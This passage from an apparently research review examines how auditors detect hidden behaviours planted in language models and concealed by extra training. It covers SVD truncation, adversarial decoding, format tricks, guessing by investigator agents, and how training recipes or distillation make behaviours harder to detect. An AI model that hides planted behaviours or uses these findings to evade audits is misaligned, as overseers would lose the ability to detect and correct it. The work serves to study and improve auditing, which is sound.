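ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

where B₁A₁ carries the behaviour and B₂A₂ the concealment. The finished model contains only the sum. If an auditor could split it again and discard the concealment, the model might go back to confessing.

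Singular value decomposition (SVD) offers one way to try. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, and writes to one direction in its output, uᵢ. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The number σᵢ, called a singular value, gives the strength of the piece. The largest one, σ₁, is the matrix's spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of all their squares is its Frobenius norm. Together these give the stable rank, a measure of how many directions really matter:

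stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

The stable rank is 1 if all the strength is in one piece and 64 if it is spread evenly over 64 pieces. Singular values of 10, 4 and 2 give (100 + 16 + 4)/100, or 1.2. When the stable rank is below 2, the strongest piece accounts for more than half of the squared Frobenius norm.

In a document-trained adapter from AuditBench's smaller Qwen set, most of the matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, even though a rank-64 adapter can hold far more directions. SVD rank truncation is based on a guess that the strongest singular component of each matrix held the planted behaviour and the weaker ones held the concealment. The method keeps only the strongest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds it to the original weights. The resulting model is then asked about itself.

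Suppose, for example, that the behaviour adapter contributes one component of strength 10 and the concealment adapter one of strength 4, in perpendicular directions. The SVD of their sum then returns exactly those two components, and keeping only the stronger one removes the concealment completely. If the strengths were reversed, the same truncation would remove the behaviour and keep the concealment. If the adapters used overlapping directions, the strongest component would mix behaviour and concealment.

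The developers tested the method on all 14 AuditBench behaviours, with both ways of planting and both kinds of concealment. They gave each truncated model 15 general prompts inviting it to disclose any unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, scored as on AuditBench. They ran the experiment nine times. Success rates were 85–98% on document-trained targets but only 18–38% on transcript-trained ones, where the method did no better than AuditBench's agent did with ordinary chat.

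One target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, it responded to a request for a confession by vaguely mentioning that it hedged too much. With the adapter truncated, it described being too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as different kinds of people.

The gap between the two sets of targets has several possible causes. Truncation can at best return the model to its state before concealment training, and at that stage document-trained models confessed far more often than transcript-trained ones. Unlike the documents, the transcripts had taught models only to perform their behaviour, not to describe it. The transcript-trained adapters also had higher stable ranks, so the strongest component held less of the total change.

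The number of training updates may be another reason. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour adapter for one pass through the data in batches of eight, so 40,000 documents gave about 5,000 updates, but 6,000 transcripts gave only 750. If more updates produced a larger change, the behaviour would be more likely to dominate the sum in the document-trained targets, and the method's success would depend partly on how many documents the builders generated.

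The developers say they have not verified their account of which piece holds which behaviour, and they know of no strong theoretical reason why training should separate the two so neatly. Truncation might work simply because it weakens the whole update and concealment disappears first. Scaling down the adapter's weights without truncating it would test that. The two adapters were separate before the builders added them, so a more direct test would be to retrain them with the published pipeline and measure how closely the strongest piece of the sum matches the behaviour adapter alone.

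AuditBench is also a favourable setting for the method because each target has exactly one hidden behaviour, as the method's developers acknowledge. The reward-model sycophant, with its 52 biases, was much harder. With only the strongest piece of each matrix, the investigator found none of the biases. With two pieces it found three, and with three pieces it again found three and also correctly suspected that reward models were involved. It could make only ten guesses, so it could have found at most ten biases. The sycophant's adapter had much higher stable ranks than the AuditBench adapters, which fits the developers' explanation. The developers suggest that an auditor could use the stable rank to choose how many pieces to keep, but they have not tested this.

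The weight trace should disappear when one training run teaches both the behaviour and its concealment, or when the behaviour is a small part of a large and varied update. Nobody knows yet whether it would remain after full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights directly and produces a different pattern of singular values from LoRA.

A later workshop paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also reports large gains on document-trained targets and results near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. It concludes more confidently that the behavioural changes from fine-tuning are "geometrically concentrated". Results from LoRA adapters on a single testbed are rather weak evidence for a general claim about fine-tuning, especially when the method does little for half of the targets.

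The workshop paper adds a second method, adversarial decoding, which needs only the models' logits. It exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model and a reference model while generating text. In the simplest version of this idea, the next token comes from the adjusted logits

ℓ_ft + α(ℓ_ft − ℓ_ref),

where α sets the amount of exaggeration. If fine-tuning raised a token's logit by 2 and α is 3, the token's odds against an unaffected one grow by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. A word too unlikely to appear in normal output can then turn up regularly. Kocher and colleagues point out a drawback of amplifying logits in this way, which is that bringing out a very unlikely word may take so much exaggeration that the text becomes incoherent.

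Adversarial decoding matched the results of SVD rank truncation. It also worked without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. This makes it the more interesting of the two for real audits, although the evidence still comes from AuditBench's targets.

### Text in the format of the training data

A method can exploit some traces without a second model. A chat model normally receives its input with markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and the assistant's answer begin. The builders train the model on synthetic documents as plain text, without these markers. AuditBench's concealment training uses chats instead, so it teaches the model what not to say as an assistant.

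An auditor can therefore leave out the markers and ask the model to continue raw text. Document training shaped the model's predictions in this setting, and concealment training had the least influence on them. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the whole prompt was the word "Dear".

The continuations a target generates can closely match the description of its planted behaviour. For each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a story about researchers discovering it in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts, and a smaller model expanded this material into the 40,000 documents. An agent that recovers a few similar passages may be able to identify the behaviour without observing it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool for generating many such continuations was particularly effective on document-trained targets, which they attribute to the training format.

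They also tried opening a user's turn and letting the model write the message, which worked well for the target that favours Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found that behaviour through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read or alter activations helped. But when the model wrote users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With a version of the tool that samples many such messages, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained target and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT concealment.

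The transcript result is hard to explain. The invented users resemble those in the transcripts, and Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model revealed its training distribution. But when they planted behaviours through transcripts, they computed the loss only on the assistant's messages, so that stage never directly trained the model to write as a user. The assistant's answers may have mentioned Anthropic often enough to make the subject more likely everywhere, including in users' messages. That would be another effect of the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found. Researchers could test this by replacing every mention of Anthropic in the assistant's training answers while leaving the users' messages unchanged.

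Generated documents also leave traces unrelated to the planted behaviour. Kocher and colleagues examined a model trained on two sets of false claims, one about baking and one about comments in Python code. They grouped the boosted tokens by which ones rise together. As expected, one group was about baking and another about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments, which they traced to the capitalised headings of the synthetic documents. The code group also contained "guard" and "Track", because the documents were full of invented products with names like CodeGuard and many of the documents included tracking numbers.

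A method that learned to recognise capitalised headings could detect that a model had trained on this kind of document without identifying anything about the model's behaviour. This would help little on a testbed where every target has a planted mechanism, but a great deal on a test that involved distinguishing planted targets from untouched models.

These format traces should weaken if the builders extend concealment training to raw text and users' messages, and document traces should disappear if the recipe uses no documents. A model can learn a behaviour through reinforcement learning, from rewards for its own answers, without any document describing that behaviour.

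### When a trace is legitimate evidence

Reading a trace is a legitimate way to audit a model. If fine-tuning on Russian politics leaves a direction in a model's activations that decodes to words about Russia, an auditor who finds it has learned something true and useful. A method that exploits such traces deserves its score if the models that auditors need to examine carry the same traces. In the decomposition A − U, a trace adds to B − C, the part that comes from the recipe, only to the extent that it is stronger in planted targets than in the models the score is supposed to be evidence about.

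*narrow finetuning is different* gives several reasons why real models might carry such traces. Companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy the results. The later stages of training a frontier model are probably much narrower than its initial training on web text. If a future model has a tendency to scheme, that tendency might be active in its internals even when scheming would serve no purpose. One commenter on the post went further, saying that every known training technique except that initial training is narrow and that the same side effects appear in frontier models.

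The objection is strongest when an auditor has both a fine-tuned model and the original it came from. SVD rank truncation has been suggested for use in this situation, on adapters that malicious actors upload for others to download. These adapters are also planted targets, but a stranger chose how to make them. When the original is available, subtracting its weights or activations is an obvious first step, and Kocher and colleagues sensibly recommend using their method early in any audit.

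Even here, a method's testbed score has to carry over to adapters that a stranger trained in their own way. Someone who uploads a malicious adapter has no reason to train the behaviour and its concealment separately, or to generate 40,000 documents that describe the behaviour. A method that relies on the constant shift is more likely to carry over than one that relies on a separable concealment adapter, because the shift appeared in several kinds of narrow fine-tuning, including some without synthetic documents. A testbed for this kind of audit should allow comparison with the original model but vary the choices an uploader could make.

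An outside auditor of a frontier model usually has no original weights to subtract from the model's current ones. If a method needs Llama's original weights, its score on Llama fine-tunes, however high, is very little evidence of how well that auditor would do. The auditor can still use the format tricks if the developer allows raw text completion, but these can reproduce a description of the behaviour only if the training data contained one. Adversarial decoding with a safety-prompted reference could also apply here, so it is worth testing on models that did not come from AuditBench's recipes.

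The developer of a frontier model is better placed, because it has earlier versions of the model. Kocher and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a section on amplifying logit differences. But the difference between two versions includes everything the developer changed, and most of those changes were intended.

Minder and colleagues came close to testing this situation when they compared planted targets with the raw language model from before chat training, so that the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted facts. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades hardly changed. This shows that a method can detect narrow training even when the comparison also includes a much broader change. It gives less reason to expect that a method can detect a behaviour learned during the broad training itself, because the builders planted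 these facts in a separate stage at the end, using documents on a single subject. Testing that case would require planting a behaviour through a small share of the examples in an otherwise ordinary chat-training run, then comparing the finished model with the one from before the run.

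## How much can an investigator agent score without understanding the model?

An investigator agent runs on a language model trained on a great deal of interpretability research, and its instructions describe the test. The training and the instructions can both help it name the right answer without learning anything from the target. These shortcuts would remain even if the builders removed every trace of the planting from the target's weights and outputs.

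### Remembering and guessing published circuits

The most detailed evidence comes from circuits that researchers found in ordinary models, without planted mechanisms. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that earlier papers had located. Most components of these circuits are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and a few are MLPs, which process each position separately.

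For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and revised its ideas until it settled on a description of what the component does. It could use the logit lens, see which words a head attends to, and replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. Claude then grouped the components by function.

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published analyses. One covers indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should predict "Mary" after reading that Mary and John are out together and that John hands something to someone. Another language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's component descriptions to one of the groups in the original paper. A match counted as correct if the paper had put the component in that group.

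| Task | Model | Components | Groups in the paper | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

The agent's explanations came fairly close to the published ones but did not match them consistently. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Haklay and colleagues compared it with a one-shot system, in which Claude wrote its description from a fixed batch of experimental results and ran no further experiments. The one-shot system did about as well. Either the fixed batch already contained most of the useful evidence, or part of both systems' scores came from something other than experiments.

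An agent might need little understanding of the model to score well. The last column of the table shows the score for giving every component the description of the largest group. An agent could do even better on the greater-than task, where the model must complete a range of years with a later year. The paper assigns all eight attention heads to one group and all four MLPs to the other. The agent knows which type of component it is examining, so it could get a perfect score with two good guesses.

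Claude could also give some of the answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit and gave it no experiments or web access, it listed the heads by layer and number. In the published answer, 16 of the 18 heads appear under the right role. GPT-5, the judge, could also describe the circuit from memory, but made more mistakes.

This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary. Its score wasn't perfect either, so an imperfect score is no evidence that an agent hasn't seen the answers.

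On entity tracking, Claude made informed guesses. The prompt lists which object is in which box, then asks what one box contains. Claude said each time that it did not know the published circuit, but it often proposed a rough algorithm like the paper's, ending with heads that attend back to the right box and copy the object. In the paper, 40 of the circuit's 64 heads have roughly that role, so this one guess could cover most of the circuit.

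To find out how much Claude relied on its memory of IOI, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results. They mixed each true result with a randomly rearranged copy,

(1 − α) · true result + α · rearranged result,

and ran both systems three times at each of seven values of α from 0 to 1. Scores changed little up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially above it. An agent that simply recited the paper would have kept its score, so memory alone cannot explain the results.

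The stable scores at lower noise are harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the right name. At α = 0.7, that name keeps about 0.26 and a random word receives about 0.61, so the random word looks more important in any one prompt. But if each prompt is rearranged differently, only the right name stands out repeatedly, and an agent comparing ten prompts could find it. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that memory could also help the agent pick it out. The drop at high noise shows that the agent follows misleading results when it receives them, but not how well it would do with no results, which would be a cleaner measure of what it already knows.

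Some of these problems are specific to circuits that researchers discovered, because the published answer may be wrong. One head in Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous-token head", but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. Grading against that label would give credit to an agent that remembered it and might deny credit to one that measured the head carefully.

Memorisation and guessing also work on planted targets once their builders publish the answers. Remembering AuditBench is less useful in one respect than remembering a GPT-2 circuit, because the circuit paper gives the role of a particular head, whereas AuditBench's list of 14 behaviours does not show which one the agent is facing. But an agent allowed ten guesses can name most of the list.

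### What the task gives away

Throughout an AuditBench investigation, an automated message reminds the agent that there is a planted behaviour to find. The instructions add that the behaviour would matter in deployment. The three most successful tools use an auxiliary model to write test inputs, and that model's instructions say that the behaviour is not harmful or toxic but relates to general worries about AI safety and alignment. This description rules out most of the odd things a language model might do, and the remaining possibilities are close to a list of the behaviours alignment researchers tend to plant.

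Suppose that this list has 30 behaviours, that each is equally likely, and that the agent knows the list. If it names ten at random, it succeeds on a third of targets without sending any of them a message. With g guesses and N behaviours, the success rate is g/N:

| Guesses allowed | 30 possible behaviours | 14 possible behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 3 | 10% | 21% |
| 10 | 33% | 71% |

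The last column is for an agent that has memorised AuditBench's 14 behaviours, assuming the judge accepts the agent's wording. Such an agent could succeed on 71% of targets by naming the same ten behaviours every time. The best of the 13 configurations that Sheshadri and colleagues tested succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

Guessing also inflates the score of an agent that does learn something from the target. Let b be the success rate of blind guessing and q the share of runs in which the agent really identifies the behaviour. If it guesses blindly in the remaining runs, its score is

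p = q + (1 − q)b, so q = (p − b)/(1 − b).

In the example with 30 behaviours, a score of 50% means the agent identified the behaviour in only 25% of runs. A fair comparison therefore requires an estimate of b.

### Running the agent without the target

The most direct way to measure b is to give the same agent the same instructions and number of guesses, but no access to the target. Nobody seems to have published this control for an investigator agent on planted targets. The control agents in Minder and colleagues' experiment lacked the clues from activations, but they could still question the target.

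The closest published test concerns tools that translate activations into words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tools need the activations. In a typical test, the target model reads a text about the United States, and the tool must use the target's activations to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same language model the text and the question without the activations.

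Across six kinds of fact, Llama answered 64% of questions correctly from the text alone. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about activations much as an activation oracle does, also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. With Ministral instead of Llama, the text-only control averaged 68% and LIT 61%. A model that knows the United States uses dollars can answer without any insight into the target.

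In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the target and the translating model different knowledge. The descriptions often reflected the translating model's knowledge instead of the target's. Similarly, an activation oracle applied to a planted target could wrongly report a typical hidden goal that it learned about elsewhere. These experiments involved neither planted behaviours nor agents, so they don't measure b on AuditBench, but they show that a no-access control can reveal that a benchmark doesn't measure what it appears to.

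AuditBench's published results give a rough upper limit on b. All four versions of a behaviour have the same answer, so a blind guesser would do equally well on each. On the hardest version, transcript-trained targets with KTO concealment, the agent averaged 22.2% across all tools. Incidental guessing therefore contributed at most about 22 points on any version, unless contact with the target misled the agent. That is too little to explain the 86.6% that the agent scored with its best tool on document-trained targets with SFT concealment, but it could explain a much larger share of the 35.5% that the agent scored overall with ordinary chat. If b were 22.2%, the formula would give a q of only 17% for ordinary chat.

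That limit applies to an agent instructed to provide evidence. A developer who tuned the agent by score could raise the score from guessing much higher, for example by telling the agent to fill unused places in its answer with common alignment concerns.

Researchers can also estimate b without running new investigations. They can take the ten candidates that an agent submitted for one target and ask the judge, for each of the other 13 behaviours, whether any candidate matches it. If candidates for the animal-welfare target also match "flattery" in a quarter of runs, then the chance of getting flattery right by accident is roughly a quarter. The estimate would be imperfect because some behaviours overlap and because a successful agent uses some of its ten candidates on the true behaviour. But it would include the judge's leniency, which the g/N calculation leaves out.

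### Clean models and false reports

A no-access control measures how often the agent guesses the right behaviour. Testing the agent on clean models, which have no planted behaviour, measures how often it reports one that isn't there. AuditBench's main experiments can't measure this false-positive rate because all 56 targets have a planted behaviour.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) ran a control of this kind in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They were training copies of Llama to imitate AuditBench targets, hoping the copies would confess more readily. To check whether the confessions would help someone who didn't already know the hidden behaviour, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sample of a model's answers to questions about itself. Claude could describe a hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none.

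When Sonnet read 50 answers from the untouched Llama model, its verdict depended heavily on Llama's system prompt. With the standard PRISM-4 prompt, Sonnet correctly concluded that there was no hidden behaviour in 53% of trials. With a prompt encouraging honesty, it did so in 49%. A third prompt forbade Llama to deny having a goal, and the rate fell to 8%. Under that prompt, Llama usually invented a goal of maximising user engagement, which Sonnet then reported.

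Under the third prompt, Sonnet reported something in 92% of trials on a clean model. Even if it reported something on every planted target, a report would multiply the odds that a behaviour exists by only about 1.09 (1/0.92). If one model in 100 had a hidden behaviour, a report would raise the probability from 1% to at most about 1.1% under the third prompt and about 2.1% under the standard prompt. Sonnet's description could still be useful to an auditor who already knew that the model had a hidden behaviour.

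Invented goals can also earn credit on planted targets. Under the third prompt, a judge counted 9% of the untouched model's answers as confessions to trying to make users emotionally attached and 6.5% as confessions to self-promotion, both of which are AuditBench behaviours. An agent that reported "maximises engagement" for every model might be right about such targets for the wrong reason.

Sonnet only read answers in this test, without choosing the questions or using any tools. A full investigator agent might do better because it could check whether a claimed goal affects the target's behaviour. It might also do worse if it were told that a behaviour was definitely there. A fair test would mix clean and planted models and tell the agent that the target could be either, since changing the instructions only for clean models would reveal which models are clean.

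The scoring could then include a penalty for false reports. Suppose a correct report earns 1 point and each wrong one costs λ. A candidate with probability π of being right is worth submitting only if

π > λ(1 − π), or equivalently π > λ/(1 + λ).

If λ is 0.1, the threshold is about 9%. A blind guess from 30 equally likely behaviours is right 3.3% of the time, so ten guesses would lose about 0.6 points on average. Blind guesses from AuditBench's 14 behaviours would also lose points on average. A guess that the agent thinks has a 50% chance of being right would gain an average of 0.45 points.

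False reports are hard to identify, because an agent shouldn't lose points for accurately describing one of Llama's original habits. Someone would have to test each reported behaviour on the target. Running the agent on the untouched base model would help by showing which of the reported behaviours Llama already had.

Allowing fewer guesses is simpler, and with one guess the blind success rate in the example falls from 33% to 3%. But a limit of one could fail an agent that had narrowed the possibilities to two, and narrowing them that far could be valuable in an audit. Researchers using AuditBench could instead ask the agent to rank its guesses, then report success for the first guess, the first three and all ten from the same runs. They would not have to choose a single limit.

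### Published answers and inherited assumptions

A no-access score won't stay fixed, because later models train on text that includes the answers. The AuditBench paper describes each of the 14 behaviours in a sentence, and Prasanna and colleagues reprint the full list in an appendix, so removing the original paper from a training set would not remove the answers. Withholding the name PRISM-4 from the agent would not help much either, because the target models learned to introduce themselves by that name.

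As a precaution, Prasanna and colleagues used an auditor whose knowledge cutoff came before AuditBench's publication. That works for one experiment but becomes less practical as better models replace the old ones. If a newer agent scores higher on the benchmark, it may be a better investigator, or its training data may have included the list of planted behaviors.

Asking the new model about PRISM-4 is a sensible first check, but a model that can't recall a list when asked may still be more likely to guess the behaviours on it than others. Comparing the no-access scores of older and newer agents would be more informative. If a newer agent guesses AuditBench's behaviours more often than an older one but does no better on unpublished behaviours of similar difficulty, contamination is the likely explanation.

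Developers can also pass on knowledge of a testbed through an agent's prompts and scaffold, the code that controls which tools it uses and how. In one AuditBench configuration, assumptions carried over from a different source, Petri. The agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, whose default scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised.

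Giving the agent Petri lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. It found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without Petri, but its successes on the target that defers to users rose from 17 to 41. Petri's assumptions lowered the overall score because its designers had not written the default scenarios for these behaviours. A scaffold tuned on AuditBench would have assumptions that fit the behaviours in that benchmark, so they would raise the score there and lower it on other models.

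Developers could catch some of this by repeating the no-access run whenever they edit a prompt. If an edit raises the score of an agent that cannot see the target, the edit added information about the answers.

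## Do scores hold when the same behaviour is planted in a different way?

An interpretability method that relies on traces left by one training recipe should do worse when researchers use a different recipe to plant the same behaviour. Testing this requires models that behave alike but learned their behaviour in different ways. Szablewski and colleagues built dozens of these models and ran the same interpretability tools on each.

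### Three behaviours and seven recipes

One group of their target models gives false advice about baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer. Another favours Italian dishes when food comes up, and a third mentions submarines in military discussions. These behaviours are harmless, and none of the training recipes teaches the model to hide them.

Most of the work used OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developers published all of its training data, which made an unusually realistic recipe possible. Late in its training, OLMo learns from 378,301 pairs of preferred and rejected answers through direct preference optimization (DPO). Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or added under 2.5% of the pairs so that the preferred answer showed the behaviour, then reran the whole stage. In this integrated recipe, the model learns the behaviour along with everything else the stage teaches.

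The other six recipes start from the finished model and train it further, as most testbeds do. They use DPO, transcript distillation or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. All seven recipes update every weight, so none leaves a separate LoRA adapter to analyse.

Combining seven recipes, three behaviours and two base models (OLMo and Gemma 3 1B) gives 42 targets. Another 14 repeat the baking targets on OLMo with the training data in a different order, and five rebuild submarine targets from differently generated data, for a total of 61.

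The tools were activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for the way representations change between layers. In the main experiments, the researchers applied all four to the difference in activations between a target and an earlier version of the model. For the activation oracle, they collected these differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. The oracle described the differences in words, and a language model that hadn't been given the behaviour used these descriptions to guess what fine-tuning had planted. The score is the share of guesses that the judges accepted.

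The two lenses had an easier test because the judge already knew the behaviour. It marked which of the 100 most probable words related to the behaviour, and the score was the total probability of those words. A high score therefore means that the behaviour is visible to someone who knows what to look for, but an auditor has to find it without knowing that in advance.

### Matching the behaviour rate

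A model that brings up submarines in every military conversation is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally, so a fair comparison of recipes needs models that show the behaviour equally often. AuditBench did not match these rates across recipes, so differences in rate may explain part of the gaps between its scores.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and amount of training for each target until the targets for a given behaviour showed it at similar rates. On 435 new prompts, nearly all of them came within six percentage points of the integrated target for that behaviour. The baking targets gave false advice in roughly 30% of answers, the Italian-food targets showed their preference in roughly 12%, and the submarine targets mentioned submarines in roughly 77%. The untouched OLMo model scored 3%, 3% and 21% on the same prompts, so the Italian-food preference is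 weak, and the planted behaviour doesn't account for all of the submarine mentions.

Szablewski and colleagues tested the trained targets in their main comparison on 1,000 ordinary prompts, and the targets showed their behaviour in at most 1% of answers. They also had a language model try to guess the behaviour from the targets' answers to unrelated prompts, without any interpretability tool. It usually failed, but it did moderately well on the OLMo submarine targets trained on documents. They therefore left all document-trained submarine targets out of their main results.

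Each training recipe was tuned to produce the same amount of behaviour, which meant letting other quantities vary. For the Italian preference, DPO without unrelated data used 2,560 examples, while DPO with unrelated data used 256, half of them unrelated, at ten times the learning rate. The experiment can therefore show that the choice of recipe matters, but it is much weaker evidence about which part of the recipe is responsible.

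It also doesn't show how much the matching itself matters. Behaviours with higher rates were generally easier to read, but the reason may be their subject matter, since submarines may be easier to spot than bad baking advice. Building the same target at several rates would separate the two explanations.

### How far the scores moved

The spread is clearest in the logit lens results. The table gives each OLMo target's behaviour rate and the highest probability that the lens assigned to relevant words at any of three layers.

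| Recipe | Baking: behaviour rate | Baking: logit lens | Submarines: behaviour rate | Submarines: logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 30.6% | 0.2% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 29.7% | 0.03% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO alone | 28.5% | 0.07% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 29.0% | 0.01% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts alone | 30.6% | 0.04% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 24.4% | 2.1% | excluded | excluded |
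| Documents alone | 23.4% | 2.4% | excluded | excluded |

Five models talked about submarines roughly equally often, but their readings ranged from 3.4% to 68.7%, and the model with the strongest behaviour had the lowest reading. Of the baking targets, the two trained on documents had the highest readings, even though they gave false advice least often.

The ranking of the recipes also varied by behaviour, with transcripts alone producing the most readable submarine target but one of the least readable baking targets. To estimate the noise level, Szablewski and colleagues had the judge for each behaviour score targets trained on the other behaviours, where any "relevant" words must be accidental. Many logit-lens readings fell below that level, so the tiny values in the baking column cannot be meaningfully ranked.

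The integrated recipe came closest to giving consistent results. With activation oracles and steering, it gave essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour on both base models. With the logit lens, however, the integrated Italian-food target had the highest reading in its group, 2.4%. But this reading came from a middle layer where, according to the study's appendix, readings for that behaviour did not rise above noise.

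The source of the data, which a benchmark builder might reasonably treat as a minor detail, mattered even when the behaviour, training objective and behaviour rate stayed the same. For the original submarine targets, the researchers rewrote the preferred answers in existing conversations, while for the rebuilt ones a language model wrote both the prompts and the answers. The rebuilt targets were harder to read with the logit lens and steering, by amounts that varied with the recipe.

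The ranking of recipes was similar on two base models, OLMo and Gemma, for Italian food but quite different for baking. Shuffling the training data made little difference to the scores of the baking targets, which is useful evidence that the gaps between recipes aren't only due to chance in a single training run. Evidence from another behaviour would be stronger, because most tools scored near zero on the baking targets, so their scores had little room to vary.

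### The same behaviour, learned from another model

Szablewski and colleagues then used the targets as teachers. Each teacher answered prompts that might elicit its behaviour, and they trained a clean student model on those answers. The teacher and student always had different base models to avoid subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model with the same base even when the training data seem unrelated to those traits.

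The researchers trained 96 students. For each combination of behaviour and base model, they used eight teachers, seven trained to show the behaviour and one only prompted to show it. Each teacher had two students, one trained only on its answers to prompts related to the behaviour and the other also trained on its answers to unrelated prompts. The researchers matched each student's behaviour rate to its teacher's, or to the integrated target's if the teacher was a prompted model. They reported results for 87 students, excluding those of the document-trained submarine targets and one that wrote incoherent text.

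Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained targets. The average fell for every behaviour on both base models, by between 5 and 55 percentage points. It was 5.6% for students of DPO teachers, 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers and 28.9% for students of transcript-trained teachers.

All students learned by transcript distillation, the same basic procedure that produced some of the directly trained targets. The difference was who wrote the answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary planted targets are easy to interpret partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student sees the behaviour only in its teacher's normal writing, so it has no such style to learn.

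Another possible reason is that most of the student's examples are ordinary baking advice. The researchers did not filter the teachers' answers for the behaviour, and a baking teacher gives false advice in only about 30% of answers. They could test this by training two students on answers from the same teacher, one on all of them and one only on those that show the behaviour, while keeping the behaviour rates equal.

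Students of prompted teachers were much easier to read, but this is only weak evidence that distillation by itself doesn't make a target hard to read, because some of these students showed the behaviour in unrelated conversations and some revealed it in their ordinary answers.

### Does diluting the training data hide the behaviour?

Mixing unrelated text into the training data should weaken the constant shift in the activations. Szablewski and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues found this mixing reliably made behaviours harder to read, even with only one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour.

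Their own experiments used equal amounts and found no reliable effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, activation-oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. The logit-lens readings that rose above noise showed a moderate tendency for diluted targets to be harder to read. Among students, adding unrelated data lowered accuracy by 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

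Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tool. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the same OLMo targets with a procedure close to Minder and colleagues' own. They decoded the average shift with Patchscope and counted the share of decoded words that related to the behaviour. Four of the eight pairs had a noticeable trace without dilution:

| Behaviour and recipe | Relevant words, behaviour data alone | Relevant words, mixed data |
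|---|---|---|
| Baking, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Italian food, DPO | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Submarines, transcripts | 3.1% | 0.2% |

In the other four pairs, no value exceeded 0.2%. Dilution nearly erased three of the four traces, as Minder and colleagues would have predicted, but left the strongest unchanged. The two papers therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Dilution often removes the average shift that Minder and colleagues' method uses, but an activation oracle can apparently still find other signs of the behaviour.

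Matching the behaviour rates may also counteract dilution, because a diluted target can need more training to show its behaviour as often as an undiluted one. The diluted DPO baking target trained on 13,504 examples, half of them about baking, and the undiluted one on 2,688, so the diluted target had about two and a half times as many baking examples. This can't explain the persistent trace in the document-trained baking pair, where the diluted target trained on fewer baking documents than the undiluted one.

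Mixing relevant and unrelated examples in equal parts is also only a mild dilution. In the integrated recipe, between one pair in 40 and one in 80 concerned the behaviour, and those targets were usually hard to read. But they also differed from the other targets in the stage at which training began and the total number of examples, among other things. A cleaner experiment would use one recipe with one, ten and 40 unrelated examples for each relevant one, while keeping the behaviour rate the same.

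Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason, because it can leave its own trace. They trained Llama models with three biases in medical reasoning and showed a language model samples of each target's and its base model's reasoning on mathematics problems. In all six comparisons, adding chat data made the target easier to tell from its base. One chat dataset contained many formatted lists, and bullet points appeared in 11.1% of the resulting models' reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the base model. The medical targets also had almost no readable shift before chat data was added, so dilution had little to improve.

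### Decision rules instead of habits

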